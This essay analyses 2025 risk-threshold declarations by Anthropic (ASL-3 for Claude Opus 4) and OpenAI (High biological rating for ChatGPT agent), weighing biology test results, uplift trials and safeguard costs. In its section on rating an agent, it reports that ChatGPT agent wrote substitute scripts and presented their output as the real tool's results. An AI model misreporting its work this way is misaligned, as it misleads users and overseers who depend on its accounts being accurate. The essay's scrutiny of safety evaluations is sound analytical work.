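# Public declarations by AI developers that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and what they tell outsiders

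## What it means to declare that a model has crossed a risk threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, that name the abilities they would consider dangerous and the precautions they would take if a model acquired them. A company makes a threshold declaration when it announces that a model has one of these abilities, or that it will treat the model as if it does. Two declarations from 2025 are the main cases here. In May, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In July, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own, and treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability. Both companies said they had not established that their model actually had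 the dangerous abilities.

How much an outsider can learn from such a statement depends on the rules behind it, which the companies wrote themselves. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 as a voluntary commitment. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar framework of capability levels, early-warning tests and mitigations. Legislators have since taken an interest, and OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document that relates its practices to Californian and European rules. In the 2025 cases, however, each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether its model had crossed it.

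### From a named danger to required safeguards

A framework starts by identifying dangers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability most closely if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The capability must also be measurable, and the harm must be one that people could not cause with older tools and that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria in April 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the automation of AI research as dangers.

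For each danger, the company then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds, High capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones.

Both companies then try to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so they test versions that lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, which it calls indicative thresholds, and can follow them with "deep dives" such as expert probing or laboratory studies. This evidence is indirect because the definitions concern people making weapons, and no company can run that experiment. Companies instead test related skills, such as finding the error in a laboratory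 protocol, and somebody has to decide what the results imply about weapons.

The last part is the safeguards. OpenAI requires them before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered standards, each with deployment measures against misuse by users and security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work). ASL-2 was the default and ASL-3 the next step up. Since October 2024 these labels have referred to safeguards and no longer to models. The common phrase "an ASL-3 model" is misleading because a model can run under ASL-3 protections without any finding that it needs them.

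### The two biology thresholds

Anthropic's threshold in the Opus 4 case is CBRN-3. Under the detailed definition in its policy, a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist" people who have a basic background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) in acquiring, making or using such weapons. A summary table in the same policy instead describes helping such people "create/obtain and deploy" the weapons. Read literally, the detailed definition covers a model that greatly eases just one stage of the work, while the table describes help with the whole process.

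OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Counterfactual assistance is help the novice would not otherwise have had. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so neither company means a complete layperson. The category excludes radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI studies separately. OpenAI prioritises biological tests as indicators for the whole category because biological threats could be more severe.

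Both definitions measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it, so the result depends on what people are assumed to have without the model. Anthropic compares full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, and assumes attackers who have funding and up to a year but start without specialised expertise. OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Since both dates are fixed, the uplift that counts towards the threshold includes whatever earlier AI models already provided. A new model could therefore cross the threshold while adding little to what a rival's product already offers. Anthropic chose its date to see how much risk the current generations of models create, and conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

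Published tests often use a different baseline. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that examined ChatGPT agent before release, compared it with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Such a comparison helps show how much capability has changed between models, but it doesn't show how much a novice with the new model would outperform a novice in 2021.

Outsiders also cannot see the more concrete criteria that Anthropic uses to apply its published definition of the CBRN threshold. The company acknowledged that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that it kept an internal list of capabilities of concern. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with organisations such as government AI safety institutes.

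### What each rule does with incomplete evidence

Tests for dangerous capabilities can show that a model meets the threshold (rule-in), show that it is safely below it (rule-out), or be inconclusive. A company makes an affirmative declaration after a rule-in. If the results are inconclusive, it may make a precautionary declaration, which means it treats the model as meeting the threshold because it cannot rule that out.

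Under its 2025 policy Anthropic had to treat an unsettled result in the same way as a rule-in. Once a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, the company had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. That case needed:

- a map of the plausible threats
- strong test evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills
- a realistic effort to draw those skills out
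- a forecast of how further training might change the results

If the case failed, the policy was explicit: "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic restated the rule when it released Opus 4, explaining that the higher standard applies if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that it is sufficiently far below. Precaution was thus built into the trigger. Anthropic even anticipated a substantial period in which its models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold and it would still be unable to rule out the risk. (Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy.)

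OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has no equivalent clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, reviews the test results and can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Two provisions favour caution. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. But starting that work does not place the model in the category, and nothing in the framework obliged OpenAI to treat an unsettled case as High. It chose to do so with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is precautionary in the same way, stating that the company could not rule out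 that a coming model had Critical capability in cybersecurity.

This difference affects what outsiders can infer when a developer makes no declaration. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, under ASL-2. Its own rule allowed this only after it had concluded that the model was sufficiently below the threshold, so keeping the model at ASL-2 implied that conclusion. An OpenAI model without the High label carried a weaker assurance, since the company could also withhold the label when the evidence was inconclusive. The contrast is limited, though, because Anthropic put no number on "sufficiently", and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination.

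A rule-in and an unsettled result both led to ASL-3 protections, so the label alone could not show which of them lay behind the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says that the company "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and calls the decision a "precautionary, provisional action". It also says that the company had ruled out any need for the stricter ASL-4. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. Neither hedge includes a probability, and the two leave room for different beliefs. A company that cannot rule something out may still think it unlikely, while a company without definitive evidence may think it probable.

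### Category, test results and safeguards

When a developer declares that a model has reached a risk category, it usually also reports its test results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. It describes the safeguards it has applied either in the same card or separately.

Test results can complicate the impression that a risk category gives. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that a version with browsing and without refusal training scored higher than earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but that every model it tested scored below the human expert median of 42%. The label "High" alone does not convey either result. Readers also could not have derived the label from these scores, because the framework has no formula for converting scores into categories.

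Safeguards also show where a company has chosen to concentrate its effort. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes real-time filters that monitor what users send to Opus 4 and what the model returns. These filters initially covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop techniques that would reliably extract long chains of help, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. An outsider can infer from this, but not from the label "ASL-3", that the company worried most about sustained help with biological weapons.

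Outsiders can infer only so much from these declarations because developers withhold details. Anthropic did not disclose the specific threats it had prioritised, to avoid encouraging attempts, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses. The missing details are often the ones that would settle an outsider's question. Governments may learn more, since Anthropic's policy included a commitment to notify a relevant US government body if a model required more than ASL-2 protection. Readers of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* have also doubted that its High label guarantees much about the strength of safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI specifies no level of assurance for its safeguards and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

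### Declarations as signals

The category is a coarse signal because it reports something that varies by degree using only a few levels. Some coarseness is unavoidable, since a company either applies the stricter protections or doesn't, but the company chooses how many levels to use. Until April 2025, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. It then dropped the lower two levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that the lower levels may not have triggered anything but argues that they helped people compare models. Without them, outsiders see no difference between a model that has barely changed and one just short of High. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a new type of capability level in certain domains in April 2026.

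The likelihood ratio of a statement determines how much a listener should change their mind on hearing it. This ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 20 of a bakery's 100 cakes contain traces of nuts, and the baker puts "may contain nuts" on 90% of those and, to be safe, on 30% of the nut-free ones. The label's likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. The label appears on 18 cakes with nuts and 24 without, so a customer who sees it should raise the chance of nuts from 20% to about 43%. If the baker labelled every cake, the ratio would be 1 and the customer would learn nothing from the label.

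The ratio depends on the claim being assessed. A "may contain nuts" label is moderate evidence that the food contains nuts and much stronger evidence that the baker has not ruled them out. Likewise, a precautionary declaration is good evidence that the developer's tests failed to clear the model, and weaker evidence that a novice could build a weapon with it. Nobody outside the companies has the counts needed to replace the percentages in the baker example with real ones. A later section uses a simple numerical model to examine how much less informative precaution makes a declaration.

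A company can make its statement more believable by acting on it. A claim to have built something dangerously capable may serve as advertising, so a developer might make it whatever its model can do. The claim would then be about as likely if it were false as if it were true (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A costly signal is a statement backed by an action that would be expensive to take if the statement were false. A baker who destroys a batch over suspected nuts is more convincing than one who prints a label, because few bakers would throw away cakes they knew to be fine.

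ASL-3 was burdensome for Anthropic. The company expected the security half of the standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. When it released Opus 4, it described more than 100 security controls, additional computing costs for the filters, and the occasional blocking of legitimate questions. A developer certain that its model was harmless would have had little reason to block paying customers' legitimate questions.

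However, the declaration is a weaker signal than the expense of the protections suggests. Better security also protects a company's most valuable property from theft, whatever the model knows about pathogens. Anthropic said it also wanted to practise using the protections and improve them before it needed them, a reason that would apply even to a model below the threshold. It added that it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out not to have crossed the threshold, which makes a mistaken declaration less burdensome. Outsiders can also check only some of the protections the company is paying for. A biologist whose harmless question is refused has direct evidence of the filters, but the public depends largely on the company's own account of the controls around the model's weights.

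## Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It switched on its ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, the first model to run under them, and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. In the announcement Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the stricter standard. It could not rule this out, was still testing the model and might later remove the protections. Its only firm finding was that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up.

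Anthropic needed that finding to release the model. Because it could not make the case for ASL-2, it had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirm, in a follow-up assessment, that the model needed nothing stricter. In the announcement, however, Anthropic described using ASL-3 as something its policy "allows" and a way to "err on the side of caution". It is fair to call the decision both required and precautionary, because the company had chosen ASL-3 for its next leading model before it knew whether its rules would require it.

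### A decision made before the tests

After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its previous model, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It had kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, but had seen better performance in every area it tested and some uplift in trials with human participants. In its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic publicly warned of a "substantial probability" that the next model might need ASL-3. An outside review of the model, *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, noted this in a section headed "ASL-3 is Coming Soon".

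This sequence limits what outsiders could learn from the label. If Anthropic was going to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 whatever the tests showed, the label was as likely to appear on a harmless model as on a dangerous one (a likelihood ratio of 1). The announcement was more informative than that only because Anthropic also made claims about its tests. It said that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some stand-in tasks for CBRN weapons work, and that some outside testers saw a difference in kind from every earlier model they had examined. Anthropic also wrote that it could not clear the model. That statement was better evidence about Opus 4 than the label, because a company merely practising its safeguards on a safe model could have said that the model was safe.

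The early decision may also have affected the testing. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, on which a high score does little to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run and usually involve trials with people. For this release, Anthropic concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It did not list determining whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 among its priorities, and because the protections were already planned, the answer would not have changed the release. An unsettled result was therefore quite likely from the start, and it is weaker evidence that the model was borderline than if Anthropic had tried hard to settle the question and failed.

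### The biology tests

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote up the results. Another internal team criticised the write-up before the company's leaders decided which standard each model needed. The testers examined many snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Anthropic gave its leaders the highest score that any snapshot had reached but mostly published the scores of the released models, so the leaders may have seen more worrying scores than the public did.

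The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the only weapons tests with published scores are biological. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by government institutes in the UK and the US. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with Anthropic, and Anthropic does not publish them. It also withheld some of its biological cut-offs and scores because it considered them too sensitive.

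The table gives the main published results that bear on ASL-3, with Anthropic's own cut-offs.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-planning trial (controls scored 25% ± 13%) | Acceptable at 2.8× or less; significant added risk at 5× or more | 63% ± 13%, or 2.53× | 42% ± 11%, or 1.70× |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
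| Long-form virology, task 2 | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Expert level or better on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology benchmark with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Laboratory-skills benchmark, four parts | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level on three |
| Expert red-teaming (probing by specialists) | None fixed | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

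The planning trial comes closest to measuring what the threshold describes, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing a group's average score by the control group's average.

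Opus 4's result, 2.53×, was within the range Anthropic had defined as acceptable, so the company could have cleared the model on this number alone. Instead, it judged that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". The control group averaged 25%, so the 2.8× limit corresponds to an average score of 70%. The Opus 4 group averaged 63%, and a gap of seven points is small for groups of this size.

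Anthropic did not explain what its ± figures mean. If they are standard errors and the groups are independent, the error is 52% of the control group's average (13 divided by 25) and 21% of the Opus 4 group's average (13 divided by 63). The square root of the sum of their squares is about 56%, which is roughly the error in the ratio of the two averages. That ratio is about 2.5, so the error is about 1.4 either way, and the uplift ranges from about 1.1× to 3.9×. This range includes 2.8× but not 5×. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group. A range of two standard errors, the more usual test, would include both 5× and no uplift.

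The ± figures might instead describe the spread between individual participants. The averages would then be more precise, and the range would narrow to roughly 2× to 3×, which still includes the 2.8× threshold. On either reading, the trial could not reliably show whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold, so Anthropic had good reason not to rely on the result to clear the model.

No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5× uplift in this trial. Scores cannot exceed 100% and the controls averaged 25%, so even a group with perfect scores would have shown only fourfold uplift. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. Opus 4 reached 0.63 if it means the assisted group's score, or 0.38 if it means the difference between the groups, in which case no model could have reached 0.8. The trial could therefore support a decision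 to clear a model much more easily than a finding that the model was dangerous.

Even a high score in the trial would not have shown that a participant could carry out the plan. Every participant made errors that the graders counted as critical failures, though Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of them than the controls. The same post describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which access to an earlier Claude produced no measurable uplift. The pilot is weak evidence in either direction because it had only eight participants and used basic procedures, and the people without Claude did surprisingly well.

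The remaining tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on virology task 1, above Anthropic's cut-off for ruling ASL-3 in. On task 2 it scored 0.720, in the middle range that called for more evaluation. Both scores count the model's best results over five attempts, and the task 2 score is also the best across several snapshots of the model. Anthropic wrote that the results increased its concern, but it did not treat the higher score as decisive.

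On the knowledge questions, by contrast, Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17 of 33, far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic put limited trust in this result because human grading had made the test unreliable. The virology benchmark was of little use because it was saturated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the expert average, so a pass no longer separated a worrying model from one that the company had cleared. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the models over three days, thought Opus 4 substantially raised the risk in certain parts of the process, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

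Anthropic published no rule for combining these results. It would have declared that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold if one score above a rule-in line had been enough, because virology task 1 produced such a score. It might have cleared the model if it had given the trial with people more weight than everything else. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable summary of the mixed evidence, but another developer could have used the same scores to defend a different judgement.

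Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 threshold than it was about whether the model had reached ASL-3, although its published evidence on ASL-4 was thinner. The ASL-4 threshold concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and Anthropic had added it to its policy only on 31 March 2025. On the creative biology test, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, close to the 0.41 ± 0.1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On four of six computational biology tests, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out line. An outside expert spent two days testing versions without safeguards and judged that Opus 4 was unlikely to help other experts to a substantially concerning degree. Anthropic described its work on this threat as preliminary and the creative biology test as weak evidence, but concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the threshold. Outsiders therefore had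 Anthropic's upper limit for the model's abilities, as well as its uncertainty about whether the model had reached ASL-3.

### What the protections cost

The expense of ASL-3 is stronger evidence of Anthropic's beliefs if the costs were large and the company bore them because of Opus 4.

The real-time filters, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, are separate language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and permissible exchanges. Running them takes extra computation, which Anthropic called "moderate" without giving a figure.

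The filters also block some harmless questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which retraining the filters to resist new attacks raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Customers overall would have seen a lower rate, since few of them ask graduate-level biology questions and Anthropic expected mistakes to affect only a narrow range of traffic. The result does suggest that biologists would bear much of the inconvenience. Anthropic reduced that burden by offering exemptions to vetted organisations with which it already had a relationship. It also offered between $1,500 and $26,000, a small sum for a company of its size, to people who reported a reliable way to defeat the filters.

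Anthropic spent more visibly on security. Under its programme of more than 100 controls, any employee who needs the model's weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access then expires automatically. The company also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, which would slow a thief because the weights are a very large file. By the release, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related jobs, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. The standard does not require protection against sophisticated insiders, an exclusion that Anthropic had widened eight days before the release.

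Anthropic had other reasons to improve its security, so the filters are better evidence about Opus 4 in particular than the security measures are. In September 2025 Anthropic still applied the filters only to the Opus 4 family. But in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic judged that it had implemented the ASL-3 standard "at reasonable costs". People buy fire insurance when it is affordable, even if they think a fire is unlikely. The expense shows that Anthropic took seriously the possibility that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but the company could still have believed that the model was probably below it.

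### Sonnet 4 on the same day

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 protections, which gave outsiders a comparison for Opus 4. If both models had received the protections, a sceptic could have suspected that the company now applied the ASL-3 label to every new model. The different treatment ruled that out but left another explanation open. Anthropic had decided in advance to protect its most advanced new model, which was Opus 4. A rule based on a model's place in the product range would have produced the same outcome as one based on biology tests.

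The scores make the product-range explanation less convincing. Sonnet 4 did worse than Opus 4 on the planning trial and both virology tasks, the tests that had raised concern. Deloitte's specialists placed Sonnet 4 near Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. The two models tied on the knowledge questions, where neither came close to the threshold. So the difference in protections matches a difference in the relevant results, even if Anthropic had decided how to treat Opus 4 beforehand.

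Anthropic wrote in the system card that Sonnet 4 "remained below" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern, but in its report on the protections it wrote that the model's improvements "did not approach" them. The scores fit only the first, milder description. Sonnet 4's virology scores of 0.55 and 0.635 were both above the 50% rule-out line, so under Anthropic's own scheme these tests did not clear the model, and it needed more evaluation. Anthropic must have relied on its other evidence to conclude that ASL-2 was enough.

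The planning trial gives that conclusion moderate support. The same rough calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range of 0.7× to 2.7×, just below the 2.8× line, but the margin is too thin to rely on. A logarithmic scale, which often suits ratios better, raises the upper end to about 3.0×. The participants had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further testing and did not expect it to change the decision. The trial also does not firmly separate the two models. The Opus 4 group's average was 21 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is 17 points on the same assumptions.

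### What outsiders could infer

Someone who saw only the label could infer that Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. A reader who knew the policy could also infer that the company had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Little of this was surprising after Anthropic's earlier warning, so the announcement gave people less reason to change their minds. The label also didn't show how close Opus 4 was to the threshold.

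The system card showed where the doubt came from. Opus 4 had not improved on factual questions about weapons, but it had improved at long tasks and at helping people draft plans, skills that matter more if building a weapon takes weeks of sustained guidance. The card also gave readers enough detail to disagree with Anthropic. A sceptic could point out that the only published trial with people gave a result in the acceptable zone, and a more worried reader could ask why a score above the rule-in line did not count as a rule-in.

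Outsiders could not tell from the label or the card whether a novice with Opus 4 would succeed in making a weapon, partly because Anthropic withheld information. It estimated real-world uplift with a probabilistic model that it did not set out in the card, and it published its safeguards report only in redacted form. Governments had more information, because the US and UK institutes tested Opus 4 before its release and Anthropic promised them a minimally redacted copy of its internal capabilities report.

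Anthropic itself wrote that the possibility of AI helping individuals make and use CBRN weapons was "not yet empirically established" and that nobody could put a well-grounded number on the risk. In September 2025 it placed the danger among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large it was. By February 2026 its newer models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but that those tests could not establish that it was high. It conceded that this uncertainty made for "a weak external case" when it asked other companies and governments to act.

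## OpenAI's High biological rating for ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 18 June, four weeks before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. It gave no date and named no model. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected "some of the successors of our o3", a reasoning model released in April, to reach that level. He was worried about novices reproducing threats that experts already know, and did not think that AI could yet create entirely new ones.

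OpenAI had been issuing similar warnings since February, when it wrote in *Deep research*, the system card for its web-research tool, that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It repeated the warning in April in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, although its Safety Advisory Group had determined that o3 did not reach the High threshold. Both times, OpenAI expected its models to cross it "in the near future".

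OpenAI's June forecast made the declaration itself less informative, as Anthropic's warning did before Opus 4. Suppose, hypothetically, that in the spring of 2025 a reader put the chance of a High label on OpenAI's next major release at 20%, and raised it to 80% after the forecast. The forecast raised the reader's estimate by 60 percentage points, and the label could add only 20 more.

The forecast may also have made the label more likely for reasons unrelated to the agent's abilities. OpenAI had told the public to expect a High model, and it had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3, which it still rated below High. This preparation made the label easier to use in July. But the forecast also makes it harder to believe that OpenAI invented the danger to advertise ChatGPT agent, because it had been publishing the same concern for five months.

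The July statement was weaker than the June forecast in one respect. OpenAI had expected models to "reach" High, but in July it said it would treat ChatGPT agent as High without having shown that the model had reached that level, so the statement did not confirm the forecast.

### A rating without a measured jump

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. The product combined deep research with Operator, an earlier tool that uses a web browser for the user, and added a terminal for running code. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI suggested that users ask it to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast.

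OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company repeated this caveat on a short summary page, so people who didn't open the full card could also see it.

It is hard to tell what evidence would have been definitive, partly because OpenAI worded the threshold in different ways. The framework refers to help that enables novices to "create" known threats. The system card refers first to help in creating severe harm, and later to helping novices to "acquire or create and deploy" known threats. A novice who has made a pathogen has not yet harmed anyone, so a model could meet the framework's wording but not the card's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also points out that OpenAI did not specify whether the threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

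OpenAI argued that its previous models were already on the cusp of High and that ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them. Each recent increase "may appear minor" in isolation, but OpenAI believed that such increases could together cause a model to cross the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the release as High.

This reasoning addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before it. Suppose the threshold is 50 points on some scale of ability, the tests cannot reliably detect a difference of less than 5 points, and successive models are at 40, 43, 46, 49 and 52. Each step is too small to detect, but the fifth model is above the threshold. OpenAI's framework allows this kind of drift, because it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that the company fine-tunes or compresses from one below High, unless there is reason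 to suspect a significant increase in capability. However, the framework defines High by comparison with the tools of 2021, not with the previous model, so OpenAI returned to the comparison its definition requires when it added up the small steps.

But adding up the steps does not show where the threshold lies. The threshold of 50 in the example is an assumption, and OpenAI had published no score at which a model becomes High. The same reasoning would have supported treating deep research as High in February or o3 in April, since OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp both times. OpenAI decided to draw the line at ChatGPT agent, but by the same reasoning it could have waited for one more model, because no test had measured a jump in capability at that step.

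Considerations other than capability could therefore have affected the timing. A High model needs safeguards before release, so a company whose safeguards are unfinished has a reason to judge that a borderline model falls just short. That reason is much weaker once the safeguards are ready. In April OpenAI was still "intensifying" its investment in safeguards, and by July it had a full set. OpenAI did not say that this influenced the rating, which the agent's new abilities could also explain. Outsiders had no way to distinguish between the two explanations.

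A rating based on accumulated progress is hard to withdraw because later models will usually be at least as capable. OpenAI was still treating its launches as High when it published *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a later model.

### The biology results

OpenAI and its outside testers mostly used a "helpful-only" version of the agent, without refusal training. The table gives the main results.

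| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | o3 with browsing: above 20% in every category | Above 20% in every category |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average human: 40% | Above 40%, like every model tested; no gain on earlier models |
| Protocol troubleshooting, 108 questions | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% | Best score of any model, but below 42% |
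| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% | Above 63% and below 80%, like every model tested |
| SecureBio, 25 virology questions | o3: answered the 10 control questions, usually failed the 15 hard ones | Same pattern as o3 |
| SecureBio, 10 hard biology questions that depend on literature search | o3: 1.5 correct on average over 10 runs | 4 correct |
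| Seven outside experts, 3–5 hours each | No comparison group | Task success of about 7.7 out of 10 |

The virology troubleshooting test could not show whether the agent was more dangerous than its predecessors, because even GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, had scored above the human average.

Protocol troubleshooting gave OpenAI a clearer sign of progress, but the scores only partly support the High rating. In April, o3 with browsing was the only model to beat the median expert, yet OpenAI rated o3 below High. OpenAI later gave that score as 43% and lowered it after doing more to correct for leaked answers. By July every model was below the median, but the agent ranked first, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision. If OpenAI had used the expert median as a fixed threshold for High, it would have rated o3 High in April and the agent below High in July.

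Eight SecureBio staff members tested the agent and placed it at roughly o3's level, except on tasks where it helps to find and analyse many sources. Their best numerical evidence for this exception comes from ten hard questions. An agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually failed and that relied on literature search, so the result supports an advantage on that kind of question, not in biology generally.

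The agent did worse than o3 on two other sets of ten questions. The product had apparently changed during the testing, and the agent was answering after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of doing long searches. These scores are therefore poor evidence of its best performance.

The seven outside experts thought the agent's knowledge approached a specialist's but found the agent less reliable at carrying out actions. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate who knew some biology would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent's errors could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars. OpenAI's definition of a novice fits the undergraduate better than the graduate student, so the experts saw the clearest benefit for people slightly above the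 level that the threshold concerns. Their ratings were impressions, because nobody compared people doing the work with and without the agent.

OpenAI had firmer grounds for placing the agent below Critical, which in biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, rated none of their conversations with the agent as Critical. They found that it could summarise published work well but gave no significant help with new designs beyond what existing resources offer. As with Opus 4 and ASL-4, outsiders learned that the developer placed the model below the higher threshold and was unsure whether it had crossed the lower one.

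### Rating an agent and not only a model

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the agent's tools. It got its best protocol score with browsing on, and OpenAI saw some benefit from browsing on the tacit-knowledge questions. SecureBio's virologists found that the agent gave more accurate citations than earlier models and made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle requests for background, experimental design and practical help in a single interaction. The underlying model had probably changed little, since the agent performed much like o3 on cybersecurity and AI research tasks, where OpenAI tested it largely without browsing. OpenAI did not rate it High in either area.

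OpenAI was therefore rating a system made up of a model, a browser, a terminal and connections to users' data. Its framework allows this because it covers agentic systems that substantially extend what is possible, as well as existing models that gain significant new features. A developer can therefore cross a threshold by giving an existing model better tools. The agent's High rating also did not automatically apply to the same model without its tools.

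The tools also introduced errors. In one SecureBio task, the agent could not install the software it needed, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results. An expert might notice the substitution, but a novice probably wouldn't.

Browsing makes test scores harder to interpret. OpenAI explained in *Deep research* that a model can look up a published answer and receive credit for a problem it did not solve. In a threat assessment, that result can still be relevant, because an attacker can use an answer whether the model found it or worked it out. The score is misleading if the model can find the answer to the test question but could not find the answer to an attacker's real problem.

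Retrieval raises a different difficulty under OpenAI's definition of High, because novices already had search engines in 2021. A fact that the agent finds with an ordinary search should count for little. Its speed and skill in combining sources could count, and the outside experts thought it might compress days of research into minutes. Whether this is meaningful assistance depends on what stops novices from succeeding. The agent helps a great deal if they mainly lack time, but the experts' remarks about laboratory skills suggest that time is often not the main obstacle.

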